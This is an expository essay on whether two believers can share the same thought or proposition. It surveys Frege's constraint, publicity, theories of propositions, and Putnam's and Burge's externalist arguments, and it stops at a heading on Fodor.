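# Whether two minds can believe the same proposition, and what sameness of content requires

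## What it means to believe the same thing

Philosophers of mind and language who study sameness of belief, and more broadly sameness of thought, ask what two people have in common when both believe, say, that the evening star is bright. In the seventeenth century John Locke described words as marks that convey thoughts from one mind to another. The modern discussion mostly starts from the German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), who held that humanity has a common stock of thoughts and hands it down through the generations. Many philosophers now doubt that thoughts pass unaltered between people who differ in so much else, though most people would agree with Frege without much reflection. Verdejo (2026), in *Sharing Thoughts about Sharing Thoughts*, divides the field into those who think that people literally share thoughts when they communicate and those who look for an alternative, such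 as similarity or some other relation between distinct thoughts.

### What could be the same

Ana and Ben stand on a beach after sunset, look at the brightest point in the western sky, and both come to believe that the evening star is bright. "They believe the same thing" could mean at least four things here.

Believing the same thing could mean having the same vehicle, which is the physical state or symbol that carries a belief's content, such as a pattern of brain activity. The content is how the belief represents the world as being. Ana's and Ben's brain states are in different heads, so they cannot share a particular vehicle, but they could have vehicles of the same kind, for instance if both silently rehearse the same English sentence. Sharing a sentence is not necessary for sharing a belief, because a Greek speaker with no English can also believe that the evening star is bright. It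 is not sufficient either. Heck's *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?* gives the example of "Today is cold". Someone who utters it on two different days expresses two different thoughts, and can coherently accept one and reject the other.

For two people to believe the same thing could mean that their beliefs have the same reference, or are about the same thing. The evening star is Venus, so a belief about the evening star and a belief about Venus have the same reference.

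Or it could mean that they think of Venus in the same way. Philosophers call a way of thinking of a thing a mode of presentation, and one thing can have many. Ana and Ben both think of Venus as the bright point in the west after sunset.

Finally, Ana's and Ben's beliefs could have the same truth conditions, meaning that they would be true in exactly the same circumstances. A proposition is what a person believes or says, as distinct from the believing and from the sentence, and propositions are what can be true or false. Having the same truth conditions is a fairly loose standard. "The shop is north of the church" and "The church is south of the shop" meet it, though one uses the idea of north and the other the idea of south.

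In the beach case, reference, mode of presentation and truth conditions all seem to coincide, so nobody has to choose between them. Suppose instead that Ben never sees the evening sky. He gets up early, sees Venus in the east before sunrise, and takes it for a star that appears at dawn, while Ana takes it for a star that appears at dusk. Each believes that the star in question is bright. Their beliefs attribute the same property to the same planet, so they are either both true or both false. But Ana and Ben think of the planet in different ways, and if they met they would not know that they agreed. If Ben decided that his star is rather dim, he would contradict Ana about Venus without either of them noticing.

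So it seems that two people can represent the same thing without sharing a content. A philosopher who holds that the content of a thought about Venus is just its reference can reply that Ana and Ben do share a content, but then has to explain in some other way why they cannot tell. *Samethinking* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, holds that successful communication, agreement and disagreement involve a relation between thoughts that is more demanding than shared reference. It also argues for the less common view that this further requirement need not be a shared content.

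### One novel, two copies

The word "same" is ambiguous even when it isn't applied to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* separates numerical from qualitative identity. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. Qualitative identity means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. A poodle and a Great Dane have some of it because both are dogs, and two poodles have more. Numerical identity also obeys Leibniz's law, the principle that if x and y are one thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Any difference between x and y therefore shows that they are two things.

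If a library owns two copies of *War and Peace* and only one has a torn cover, then by Leibniz's law the copies are two objects. Yet two people who each read a different copy have read the same novel. The usual terms for this distinction come from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page holds about twenty instances of "the" although English has only one word "the". He called the word a type and its instances tokens. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, applies the distinction to novels and mental states as well. *War and Peace* has been printed thousands of times, though no single copy has, and pain is common after surgery, though no single pain is.

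Ana's state of believing that the evening star is bright is a token. It belongs to her and occurs at a particular time, and it is as distinct from Ben's as one copy of a novel is from another. So if they believe the same thing, something other than these two states must be the same. *The Publicity of Thought* (Onofri, 2017) describes two views of what that is. Some philosophers take thoughts to be mental representations, so that Ana and Ben have two tokens of one type. Others take thoughts to be abstract propositions, so that Ana and Ben have two representations that express one and the same proposition. Much of the debate doesn't depend on which view is right, and below "thought" means whatever a person can entertain, accept or reject, on either view.

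On either view, someone still has to say which features of a token matter. Two copies of a novel can be the same work but different editions or translations, so whether they are the same book depends on which of these the questioner means. Beliefs raise the same difficulty. In *Thinking Alike*, Valente (2020) imagines a computer specialist and a layperson who both assent to "Floppy disks can store 1.44 megabytes", though the layperson knows only that megabytes measure the size of programs. Valente's first reaction to the question of whether the two think the same is to ask in which respect. One common way to describe such a pair is to distinguish a concept, which is a component of what someone thinks, from a conception, which is what a particular person takes to be true of the things the concept covers. The specialist and the layperson would then share one concept of a megabyte but have very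 different conceptions. This distinction doesn't explain what makes their concept the same.

Valente proposes asking an easier question instead, whether the layperson would understand the specialist who uttered that sentence. Most people would say yes, and either speaker could learn something from the other. On this approach, thoughts are theoretical posits, and the range of facts they help to explain justifies including them in a theory.

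### The jobs of sameness

Agreement and disagreement are the most obvious of these facts. Two people disagree when one accepts what the other rejects; otherwise, they are talking past each other. People can agree without any contact. In *Shareability of Thought and Frege’s Constraint*, Bourdoncle considers someone in Paris in 1886 and someone in Paris in 2020 who each silently affirm that 2 + 2 = 4. It would be odd to deny that they think the same thing merely because they never spoke to each other.

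A second job of shared content is to explain communication. Heck describes a "Naïve Conception of Communication". Suppose I believe that John has gone fishing, and I say so. You recognise which belief my words express, because they mean just what I believe, and if you trust me you come to hold that same belief. Now suppose John also goes by the name Jack, but neither of us knows this. When I say "John has gone fishing", you come to believe that John has gone fishing, but not that Jack has. The conception can explain this if the two thoughts are different. Heck calls the conception naïve because it is the natural first idea, but goes on to argue that it is indefensible.

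Memory requires that one person can believe the same thing at different times. If Ana forms her belief on Monday and her memory works, she still holds it on Friday. Changing her mind also requires the same content on both days, because she has to reject on Friday what she accepted on Monday.

A man runs up to a woman and hugs her because he believes that she is Susan. He does not know that Susan is also Sarah, and he would have stayed where he was had he believed that she was Sarah. Heck uses this case to argue that beliefs must differ even when their reference is the same, since otherwise they could not explain the man's behavior.

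Lastly, people report beliefs, and "Ana and Ben both believe that the evening star is bright" seems to give both believers the same object of belief. Heck warns against confusing this job with the previous one. Settling how finely beliefs differ doesn't settle how finely English sentences record the differences, or vice versa. The beliefs about Susan and Sarah may differ even if the difference doesn't affect whether an English report of them is true.

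A single relation may not be able to do all of this. Suppose two friends talk on the telephone during a storm. One thinks "It is raining here", and the other, with the same town in mind, thinks "It is raining there". They agree and have communicated successfully, but only the first has a reason to fetch an umbrella. If agreeing means sharing a thought, the shared thought does not explain why they act differently. The *Critical Notice* of the essay collection *Sharing Thoughts* (2025) considers two solutions. One is to keep the shared thought and add that people can entertain it from different perspectives, which preserves a single notion of thought but makes the account more complex. The other, to which the reviewer is more sympathetic, is to deny that communication needs a shared thought and explain it instead by the speakers' joint effort to keep track of what they are talking about. Communication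 and action then have separate explanations.

### Publicity and Frege's constraint

Two principles sum up most of these demands. The first is publicity, the principle that different thinkers can, and often do, have the same thought. Onofri ties it to communication and memory. If two people communicate successfully, they can entertain the same thought, and a person who entertains a thought now can entertain the same one later if her memory succeeds. He admits that this is not fully precise, since it leaves open exactly which thoughts the two must share, and adds that defenders of publicity have produced nothing more rigorous.

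The second principle is Frege's constraint, that two thoughts are different if a rational person can accept one while rejecting the other. Onofri's more careful version concerns thoughts t₁ and t₂ through which someone thinks of an object x. If she can rationally believe at the same time that x is F, thinking of it through t₁, and that x is not F, thinking of it through t₂, then t₁ ≠ t₂.

The standard illustration uses two old names for Venus, "Hesperus" for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. An astronomer knows both names but does not know that they refer to the same planet. She accepts that Hesperus is bright but rejects the claim that Phosphorus is bright. She is mistaken about the sky, but her reasoning is sound, and she could not discover the mistake by reflection alone. If the two thoughts were one, she would be accepting and rejecting the same thing at once, which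 is plainly irrational. So by Frege's constraint, she has two thoughts.

Publicity comes into conflict with this constraint when a theory supplies a criterion of the form "thought a is the same as thought b if and only if ...". A coarse criterion counts many pairs of thoughts as the same, and a fine one counts few. Sameness of reference (of the planet and of the property) is a coarse criterion. It makes sharing easy, since everyone who takes Venus to be bright has the same thought, but it merges the astronomer's two thoughts and so violates the constraint. Onofri's example of a fine criterion is a holist one, on which two thoughts are the same only if their inferential connections match exactly. This criterion separates the astronomer's thoughts, because she is ready to infer that the brightest body in the evening sky is bright from "Hesperus is bright" but not from "Phosphorus is bright".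 But her thought about Hesperus also connects to whatever she believes about other planets and the solar system. Someone else would have the same thought only if all those further beliefs matched hers, which almost never happens.

Bourdoncle imagines sorting every token thought into boxes, with two tokens in the same box just when they are the same thought. Frege's constraint requires smaller boxes than sorting by reference would give, while publicity requires that at least some boxes hold more than one token. Many ways of sorting meet both requirements, so the principles do not contradict each other as they stand.

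A contradiction can arise once a better-informed person joins the conversation. The astronomer has two thoughts, h (Hesperus is bright) and p (Phosphorus is bright). Her colleague has long known that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, and he has a single thought about its brightness, v. When she tells him that Hesperus is bright, he understands her by thinking v. If successful communication requires both people to have the same thought, then h = v. Later she asks him whether Phosphorus is bright, and he again understands her by thinking v, so p = v. Since identity is symmetric and transitive, h = p. But Frege's constraint already implies that h ≠ p.

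At least one step must be wrong, though it is not obvious which. Perhaps the colleague has two thoughts, one for each name, or perhaps one of the two exchanges did not fully succeed. A philosopher could also deny that communication requires a shared thought, or could reject Frege's constraint. Onofri reports that Mark Crimmins, Richard Heck and Brian Loar each argued against publicity using cases where the two principles conflict. He thinks both principles survive if the relations between thoughts determine which thoughts are the same. Valente weighs publicity against several other plausible claims about thought and reluctantly concludes that publicity should be rejected.

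Valente points out that Frege's constraint applies only to what one person can believe at one time. It therefore cannot settle whether two people have the same thought. Suppose Ana accepts that the evening star is bright and Ben rejects it. If one rational person did both at once, that would show that there were two thoughts. Between two people it is ordinary disagreement, and if anything it suggests that they disagree about a single thought. Whether two people have the same mode of presentation is no easier to settle. Prosser (2019), in *Shared Modes of Presentation*, notes that this question has seemed particularly hard for theories that treat concepts as simple mental symbols or files.

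*Bootstrapping our way to samesaying* (Schroeter 2012) states two closely related requirements for the meanings of words. When two uses of a word have the same meaning, thinkers should immediately take both to concern the same thing. Sameness of meaning should also allow open-ended variation in what speakers understand about that thing. The astronomer's case shows that sameness of reference alone does not meet the first requirement. Requiring a detailed match in understanding would violate the second, as the layperson and the specialist show.

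### Five accounts of what believers have in common

Philosophers have given five main accounts of what Ana and Ben share when both believe that the evening star is bright.

- They stand in the relation of believing to one proposition, an abstract object that is true or false whether or not anybody believes it.
- Their beliefs have the same content because of facts partly outside their heads, such as which planet they have seen and how their community uses its words; this is externalism.
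- Their beliefs play the same or a similar conceptual role, meaning the pattern of inferences and uses in which a concept takes part, and holists, who make content depend on all or very many of a thinker's other states, usually settle for similarity.
- Whoever says that Ana and Ben both believe it draws an analogy between their states and a state of his or her own, and the sameness is relative to that comparison.
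- Their thoughts stand in a relation of coordination, a link that lets the two of them treat the thoughts as about one thing without a further belief that the evening star Ana means is the one Ben means.

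## Propositions as common objects of belief

On the simplest account of what Ana and Ben share, they both believe one thing. Each has a separate belief, but the two beliefs have the same object, much as two people can look at one planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* traces this idea to the Stoics of the third century BC, who separated words from what people say with them and held that only what is said is true or false. Frege gave the argument that still frames the discussion.

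### Frege's argument against private thoughts

Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), uses "thought" for whatever can be true or false, so a Fregean thought is a proposition. He asks whether thoughts belong to a person's inner world, along with the sensations, moods and wishes that he calls ideas. He attributes four features to ideas. Nobody can see or touch an idea. People have ideas as contents of their consciousness. An idea needs a bearer, as a pain needs someone to feel it. And each idea has only one bearer.

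Most of the argument rests on the fourth mark. When Frege and his companion look at the same strawberry, each has his own visual impression of it. They cannot check whether their impressions match, because comparing them would require bringing both into a single consciousness. Frege then supposes, for the sake of argument, that thoughts are ideas.

1. Each idea has exactly one bearer, so each thought has exactly one bearer.
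2. Two people who accept the theorem of Pythagoras therefore accept two different thoughts. Strictly, nobody may speak of "the" theorem of Pythagoras, only of "my" theorem and "his".
3. If one person accepts his theorem and another rejects hers, they do not contradict each other, because they are concerned with different things.
4. There is then no science on which many people could work together. Each person has at most a private science.

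If thoughts were ideas, each belonging to one mind, Frege says a dispute would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket and understands "genuine" in his own way. But people do contradict each other and work on a common science, so Frege concludes that thoughts are not ideas. He argues that they are not things in the outer world either, because nobody perceives them with the senses. He therefore places them in "a third realm", whose members are imperceptible like ideas but, like trees, need no bearer. On his view, the theorem of Pythagoras was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet was already pulling on other planets before anyone saw it.

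Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, notes that Frege claims more than once that positing what he calls thoughts explains how science and communication can be objective across different people. The view also allows people to associate different ideas with the same sense. In *On Sense and Reference*, Frege gives the example of Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse. Someone who paints horses may have a different idea on hearing the name from someone who rides or studies them, but the name can have the same sense for all of them. On this view, anyone can grasp any thought, except for certain thoughts that people have about themselves.

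The argument shows that what people disagree about is not private, but it doesn't show that it is timeless or independent of thinkers. Frege's ideas are tokens, and two tokens can be of one type, as two headaches can. So a philosopher who takes thoughts to be types of mental state can agree that no two people share a token and add that two mathematicians can have tokens of one type. On this view, they contradict each other when one accepts and the other rejects a thought of that type. This philosopher must still say what makes two tokens belong to one type. Resemblance is not enough, since a genuine banknote and a forgery can look exactly alike.

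### "There is something they both believe"

A second argument starts from an ordinary inference. If Ana believes that Venus is bright, and Ben believes that Venus is bright, then there is something they both believe. "There is something" normally introduces a thing, and here that thing would be a proposition.

People reason about what others believe as if it were a range of things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr, so Charles believes that cats purr. Ordinary logic explains why this inference is valid if "that cats purr" picks out an object and the first premise means that, for every x, if Thomas said x, then Charles believes x. This makes belief harder to dismiss than other cases of things having something in common. When two tomatoes are both red, philosophers who distrust abstract objects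 can reply that it doesn't follow that each tomato is related to a further entity, redness.

The logician Arthur Prior (1914–1969) accepted such inferences but denied that they bring in an object. "Something" need not stand in for a name. If Ana is patient and Ben is patient, there is something that they both are, and what they both are is patient, which is an adjective. Prior divided "Ana believes that Venus is bright" into "Ana", "believes that" and "Venus is bright". The middle part takes a name on its left and a whole sentence on its right. It behaves like a verb at one end and like "and" at the other. The conclusion about Ana and Ben then becomes:

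For some p, Ana believes that p and Ben believes that p.

The letter p takes the place of a sentence, and a sentence does not name anything. The inference about Charles also comes out valid, since for every p, if Thomas said that p, then Charles believes that p.

Some facts about English favour Prior. "I imagine that it will snow this year" can be true when "I imagine the proposition that it will snow this year" is false, which is odd if the words after "imagine" pick out the same thing in both sentences. But "find" behaves similarly, since someone can find that a room is a mess without finding the fact that it is a mess. The philosopher Jeffrey King attributes these failures to grammar, because some verbs do not take a noun phrase and others change their meaning when they do. Against Prior, "John believes Goldbach's conjecture" has a noun phrase where he needs a sentence, so he has to paraphrase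 it, perhaps as "for some p, Goldbach conjectured that p and John believes that p".

Prior's reply seems to me to block the quick inference from the grammar of belief reports to objects of belief, but it doesn't remove the question of sameness. His formula uses the letter p twice, and we still need an account of when Ana and Ben both believe that p, for a single p. Sayward (2006), in *What Is the Logic of Propositional Identity?*, holds that no predicate expresses the identity of propositions, so the usual axioms for identity do not govern it, and proposes axioms to add to Prior's own. Those who do believe in propositions must also say when propositions are the same. *Belief and Propositions* reports a common complaint that there is no agreement on when two sentences express the same proposition, and that the word "proposition" therefore has no clear meaning.

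*Belief and Propositions* also notes that the American philosopher W. V. Quine was far less uneasy about classes, because there is a clear criterion for when two classes are the same. Each of the theories below can be read as an attempt to give such a criterion for propositions.

### Propositions made of objects and properties

In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Bertrand Russell took a proposition to be a complex of the things it is about. The proposition that Venus is bright contains the planet itself and the property of being bright. Frege could not believe this. He wrote to Russell that Mont Blanc with its snowfields is not a part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high, and Russell replied that the mountain, with its snowfields, is a part of it.

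On this view, two people believe the same proposition when their beliefs concern the same objects and properties, combined in the same way. The combination matters because "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Cassio loves Desdemona" involve the same people and the same relation but are different propositions. This condition is easy to meet. If Ana sees Venus at dusk, Ben sees it at dawn, and each believes it is bright, they believe the same proposition, which consists of Venus and brightness, whatever else they think about the planet.

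Spencer (1998), in *On the Metaphysics of Belief*, describes a man called Ed who believes that Hesperus is Hesperus but apparently not that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If names contribute only their bearers, the two sentences express the same proposition, and Ed cannot both believe it and fail to believe it. Russellians typically answer that the two reports about Ed's beliefs cannot differ in truth value, even though they seem to. This keeps the theory consistent, but some other part of psychology must then explain Ed's evident ignorance.

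Beliefs about things that don't exist raise a different problem. In the nineteenth century, several astronomers believed that a planet they called Vulcan orbited between Mercury and the Sun. They seem to have agreed, but the proposition they shared could not contain the planet, because there was no such planet.

Russell gave the theory up within a decade. By 1912 he held that when Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, Othello stands in one relation to three things (Desdemona, loving and Cassio) rather than to a single proposition. On this theory, two people who make the same judgement are related to the same things in the same order, and they need no further common object.

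### Sets of possible worlds

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker starts from the idea that believers distinguish between ways the world might be and act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. Philosophers call a complete way the world might be a possible world, and Stalnaker holds that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

Let W be the set of all possible worlds, and let B(Ana) be the set of worlds compatible with everything Ana believes. Then Ana believes a proposition P just when B(Ana) ⊆ P, meaning that P is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Ana and Ben both believe P when B(Ana) ⊆ P and B(Ben) ⊆ P. B(Ana) and B(Ben) can otherwise differ in any way, so two people with very different opinions can share a belief. The theory also has a sensible consequence for the earlier pair of sentences about the shop and the church.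 They are true in the same worlds, so whoever believes one believes the other.

Mathematics poses a problem for the theory. If 2 + 2 = 4 is true in every possible world, the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 is W itself. The theorem of Pythagoras (taken as a theorem of Euclid's geometry) is also true in every world, so it is W as well, as is every other theorem. Frege's common science would then contain only one true mathematical thought. Everyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would believe every theorem, including those that nobody has yet proved. Ana could not fail to believe them, because B(Ana) ⊆ W whatever she believes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, everyone already believes it. If it is false, it holds in no world, so nobody with consistent beliefs believes it.

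Stalnaker calls this the problem of deduction and gives a two-part reply. First, he treats mathematical ignorance as ignorance of how sentences relate to propositions. A pupil who doubts that the square root of 2 is irrational doubts whether the sentence "The square root of 2 is irrational" expresses W, rather than W itself. What a sentence expresses is contingent, so when two people disagree about a theorem, they disagree about the contingent proposition that the sentence expresses W.

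One objection is that the pupil may know what all the words mean and how they combine. What the sentence expresses follows from that knowledge, so she should already believe that it expresses W. The second part of Stalnaker's reply is that a person can have several belief states, each of which guides some of her actions, without ever combining them. Suppose that one state contains P, another contains Q, and R follows only from P and Q jointly. She then believes P and believes Q, but may not believe R until she combines the two states. A proof helps her do this. Separate states help only because the information she has to combine is about sentences. They would not be enough on their own, since each is still a subset of W.

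Stalnaker's reply explains how calculation can teach people something, but it makes it harder to say that two people learned the same thing. Suppose a Greek geometer and a modern English pupil both work through a proof of the theorem of Pythagoras. On Stalnaker's account, the geometer learns something about a Greek sentence and the pupil learns something about an English one. The proposition they share, W, is one they both believed before they started. A defender can say that they made similar discoveries about two notations, but common objects of belief were meant to explain how they could discover the same thing.

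### Types of mental act

Peter Hanks, in *Structured Propositions as Types* (2011), and Scott Soames, in *What Is Meaning?* (2010), start from a different worry about Russell's theory. Venus and brightness, taken together, do not represent anything as being so, just as a list of two items is neither true nor false. Hanks and Soames propose that thinkers do the representing. When Ana predicates brightness of Venus, that is, represents Venus as bright, she performs a particular act at a particular time, and the act is accurate if Venus is bright. On their view, her act is a token of a type, and the proposition is that type.

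On this view, Ana and Ben believe the same proposition when both perform, or are disposed to perform, acts of the type *predicating brightness of Venus*. Different theorems no longer count as the same proposition, because adding 2 to 2 and thinking about triangles are different acts. The view also builds a positive theory from the earlier objection to Frege, since people can share act types, which are not private but still involve thinkers.

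The problem is that every act belongs to many types. When Ana predicates brightness of Venus, she also does so while thinking of it as the star of the evening, and perhaps in silent English. If the proposition is the first of these types, Ana at dusk and Ben at dawn believe the same thing, but the astronomer's two thoughts become one, as they did for Russell. If it is the second, the astronomer has two thoughts, but Ana and Ben no longer believe the same thing. In later work, Soames allows both types, accepting propositions that represent the world in the same way but differ in what a thinker must do to entertain them. This fits the cases, but it means that the question of whether two people believe the same thing has no answer until someone chooses a type.

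Hanks and Soames disagree about whether predicating a property of something commits the thinker to its having that property, and this affects which thinkers share a proposition. Frege separated grasping a thought from judging that it is true, and held that a question and the matching assertion contain the same thought. Soames keeps something like this separation. On his view, to predicate brightness of Venus is only to entertain the proposition that Venus is bright, and belief adds a commitment. Hanks holds that predicating already commits the thinker, and that asking a question is a different kind of act. Ana, who believes that Venus is bright, and Ben, who only wonders whether it is, would then not share a type of act. That seems wrong, because what Ana believes would answer Ben's question. Hanks also has to explain how someone can say "If Venus is bright, we can find it" without judging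 that Venus is bright, and he holds that the "if" cancels the commitment.

Propositions that nobody has ever thought pose a difficulty for views on which propositions depend on what thinkers do. It could have been true that there are rocks even if no thinkers had ever existed. If a proposition must exist to be true, then the proposition that there are rocks could exist without thinkers. One reply is that a type of act can exist even if nobody performs it. Another is that a proposition can correctly describe a situation in which it would not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this second reply with a picture that depicts a world without pictures.

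### Grasping a proposition

If one of these theories is correct, and there is a single entity for Ana and Ben to believe, what connects Ana with that entity rather than another? Frege calls the connection "grasping" and admits in a note that the word is a metaphor. He adds that although a thought is not part of anyone's consciousness, something in the thinker's consciousness must aim at it. This is distinct from the thought, just as a person's idea of the star Algol is distinct from Algol. Frege does not say what makes it aim at one thought rather than another, and Burge finds that he showed no special interest in explaining the metaphor.

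Frege argues that grasping a thought is no stranger than seeing an object. Two people who look at the same tree have different retinal images and visual impressions, but they see the same tree. Impressions alone would leave each of them confined to an inner world. Even perception therefore requires something non-sensible, and something non-sensible might also give people access to thoughts. This answers a critic who thinks that only the senses give us access to anything outside our own minds, but it doesn't explain how two people come to grasp the same thought.

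Interpreters disagree about how, in Frege's view, people grasp thoughts. Wolfgang Malzkorn takes Frege to mean that they do so by means of ideas, while Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, argues that language makes grasping possible. If Malzkorn is right, we still need to explain how Ana and Ben can grasp the same thought through private ideas. Language is more promising because people share it, but Frege's examples show that sharing a sentence isn't enough. Leo Peter knows Dr Gustav Lauben as the only doctor living in a certain house, while Herbert Garner knows only when and where Lauben was born. Frege says that the two men connect different thoughts with the same sentence about Lauben and, as far as the name is concerned, do not speak the same language. Sterrett (2004), in *How Many Thoughts Can Fit in the Form of a Proposition?*, argues that in Frege's eventual view a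 sentence ideally expresses exactly one thought. Ordinary speakers would have to meet that ideal for a shared sentence to guarantee a shared thought.

The later theories identify propositions with different entities but leave a similar question open. Spencer asks how people come to stand in any interesting relation to propositions, given that abstract objects have no causal effects on people. Russell's propositions contain Venus, which does affect people, but the light, the air and the glowing patch in her visual field also affect Ana's eyes, so something has to determine that her belief is about the planet. Stalnaker holds that which worlds belong to B(Ana) depends on what her states indicate about her surroundings in good conditions and on how they guide her actions, so the explanation comes from those facts about her and not from the set. Hanks and Soames have to explain what makes an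 event in Ana's brain an act of predicating brightness, and what makes it an act of predicating brightness of Venus in particular.

Propositions may be a way of recording agreement between believers, much as numbers are a way of recording that two rooms are equally warm. Two rooms at 20 degrees share a number, but each is at that temperature because of the motion of its molecules. If propositions work the same way, Ana and Ben have the same belief because of facts about them, their surroundings, or both.

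## Content fixed by the world and the community

Externalists hold that the content of a belief depends in large part on the believer's surroundings. On their view, two people can have beliefs with the same content even if little inside them matches, because both are connected to the same planet or belong to the same community.

### Water on two planets

In *Meaning and Reference*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) attacked two assumptions about word meaning that he thought nobody had challenged (Putnam 1973). The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two speakers in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

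Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth. A liquid that looks and behaves like water fills its lakes and falls as rain, and the inhabitants who speak "English" call it "water". But it is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth at that time, and Oscar₂, his duplicate down to the interior monologue, lives on Twin Earth. When Oscar₁ says "water" he is talking about H₂O, although he doesn't know its chemical composition, and Oscar₂ is talking about XYZ. They are in the same psychological state, but the word "water" has a different extension for each of them.

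On Putnam's account, "water" already applied only to H₂O in 1750. Suppose someone teaches the word by pointing at a glass and saying "This liquid is called water". Something is then water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what the community has called "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. So someone who called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet detect the mistake.

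In Putnam's other example, he admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of the one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he says "elm", the word applies to elms and not to beeches. He does associate each kind of tree with a different word, but that doesn't explain the difference. On a Twin Earth where people have switched the two words, Putnam's duplicate has the same associations but means beech when he says "elm".

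Putnam explains the elm case by a division of linguistic labour. Some members of the community can tell elms from beeches, and the rest rely on them, much as people who wear gold rings rely on the few who can test gold. This can't explain the water case, because in 1750 there were no experts on water's composition to rely on. The samples determined what "water" applied to.

In both examples, people who are alike inside have different beliefs. For the question of what two believers share, it matters more that people who differ inside can have the same belief. Putnam and a forester have very different things in mind when they say "elm", but they are talking about the same trees, so the forester can correct him.

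### From words to thoughts

Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words, and he was willing to describe the two Oscars as duplicates in their thoughts. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) argues that their thoughts differ as well. In his version, Adam on Earth hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart on Twin Earth says the same words to himself but has never had contact with water or with anyone who has. He hopes for something else, which Burge calls "twater".

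Putnam suggested that "water" works a little like "here", and means roughly "the liquid around here". If so, Adam and his counterpart could have thoughts with the same content about different liquids, just as two people in different towns can both think "It is cold here". The environment would then affect what a thought is about, but not its content. Burge replies that "water", unlike "here", does not change its reference when the speaker moves. If Adam flew to Twin Earth and said of a lake there "That is water", he would be wrong. Putnam later gave up the comparison, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*.

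Burge rejects the objection that XYZ is simply another kind of water, because a sceptic who says this would have to make parallel claims about aluminium and helium, which he finds completely implausible. These substances also help with a smaller difficulty. Human bodies contain water, so Adam and his counterpart could not be exact physical duplicates in the water example, but their bodies need not contain any aluminium.

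Thoughts can be inside the head even if their content depends on things outside it. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared them to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

### The arthritis argument

The physical environment varies in these cases. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) had already described a case in which only other people's use of a word differs.

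The argument begins with a patient who has many correct beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor, the doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

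Next, Burge imagines that the patient grows up in a different community but has exactly the same physical history, sensations and inner speech, up to the moment he tells the doctor of his fear. Doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople there also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. His use of the word, which was a mistake in the first community, is standard in this one.

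Burge then argues that the patient in the second community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. The word "arthritis" applies to a different range of conditions there, so it does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word for arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. His beliefs are instead about the wider complaint, which philosophers often call "tharthritis". Considered apart from other people, he is the same in both situations, but the contents of his beliefs differ. Burge concludes that the social environment makes the difference.

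For shared belief, the important part is the opening scene. If the patient really believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, then he and the doctor have one concept, and they disagree about where the disease can occur. But the comparison of the two communities does not establish this by itself. Segal (2006), in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, separates two claims that are easy to run together:

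- Expert opinion helps to determine what a speaker's concept applies to, and a difference in what it applies to is a difference in content.
- Each public word has a single content, and every minimally competent speaker who uses the word expresses that content.

The first claim is enough to distinguish the patient in one community from the patient in the other, but only the second implies that the patient and the doctor share a concept in the full sense.

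### Dalton's atoms

Burge's argument depends on distinguishing a concept from a person's conception of the things it covers. The patient has the concept of arthritis and a faulty conception of the disease, which someone nearby could correct. But the English chemist John Dalton (1766–1844), who believed that atoms are indivisible, was one of the people from whom his contemporaries got their idea of an atom.

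Verdejo, in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, compares Dalton with John, an educated person today who believes that atoms are not indivisible. It seems that each man really has the belief ascribed to him, that both beliefs are about atoms, that the two men understand atoms differently, and that they disagree. Many theories hold that people who understand something differently have different thoughts about it. If so, Dalton and John have different thoughts, and it is hard to say what they disagree about. Supposing that they could sort this out in conversation doesn't help, because Dalton could not have identified John's thought, and people can disagree without ever interacting.

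Verdejo's solution is to put the difference in understanding outside the thing believed. Let Ia be the proposition that atoms are indivisible, let B stand for belief, and let U_x(p) be the understanding that a person x has of a proposition p. Then:

Dalton: B(d, Ia) and U_d(Ia)

John: B(j, ¬Ia) and U_j(¬Ia)

One man believes what the other denies, so they disagree. They also understand "atom" differently, as we can see from what each is willing to call an atom.

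This describes the case clearly, but it assumes that both men have the concept a and doesn't explain why. A critic could say that Dalton's word meant "smallest indivisible particle of an element", so his beliefs were about something that does not exist. The externalist can answer that Dalton used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and that the particles actually responsible for this are divisible. That answer resembles Putnam's story about water more than the arthritis argument. Deferring to the experts of his time would not have helped Dalton, because they agreed with him.

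### Fodor's causal account

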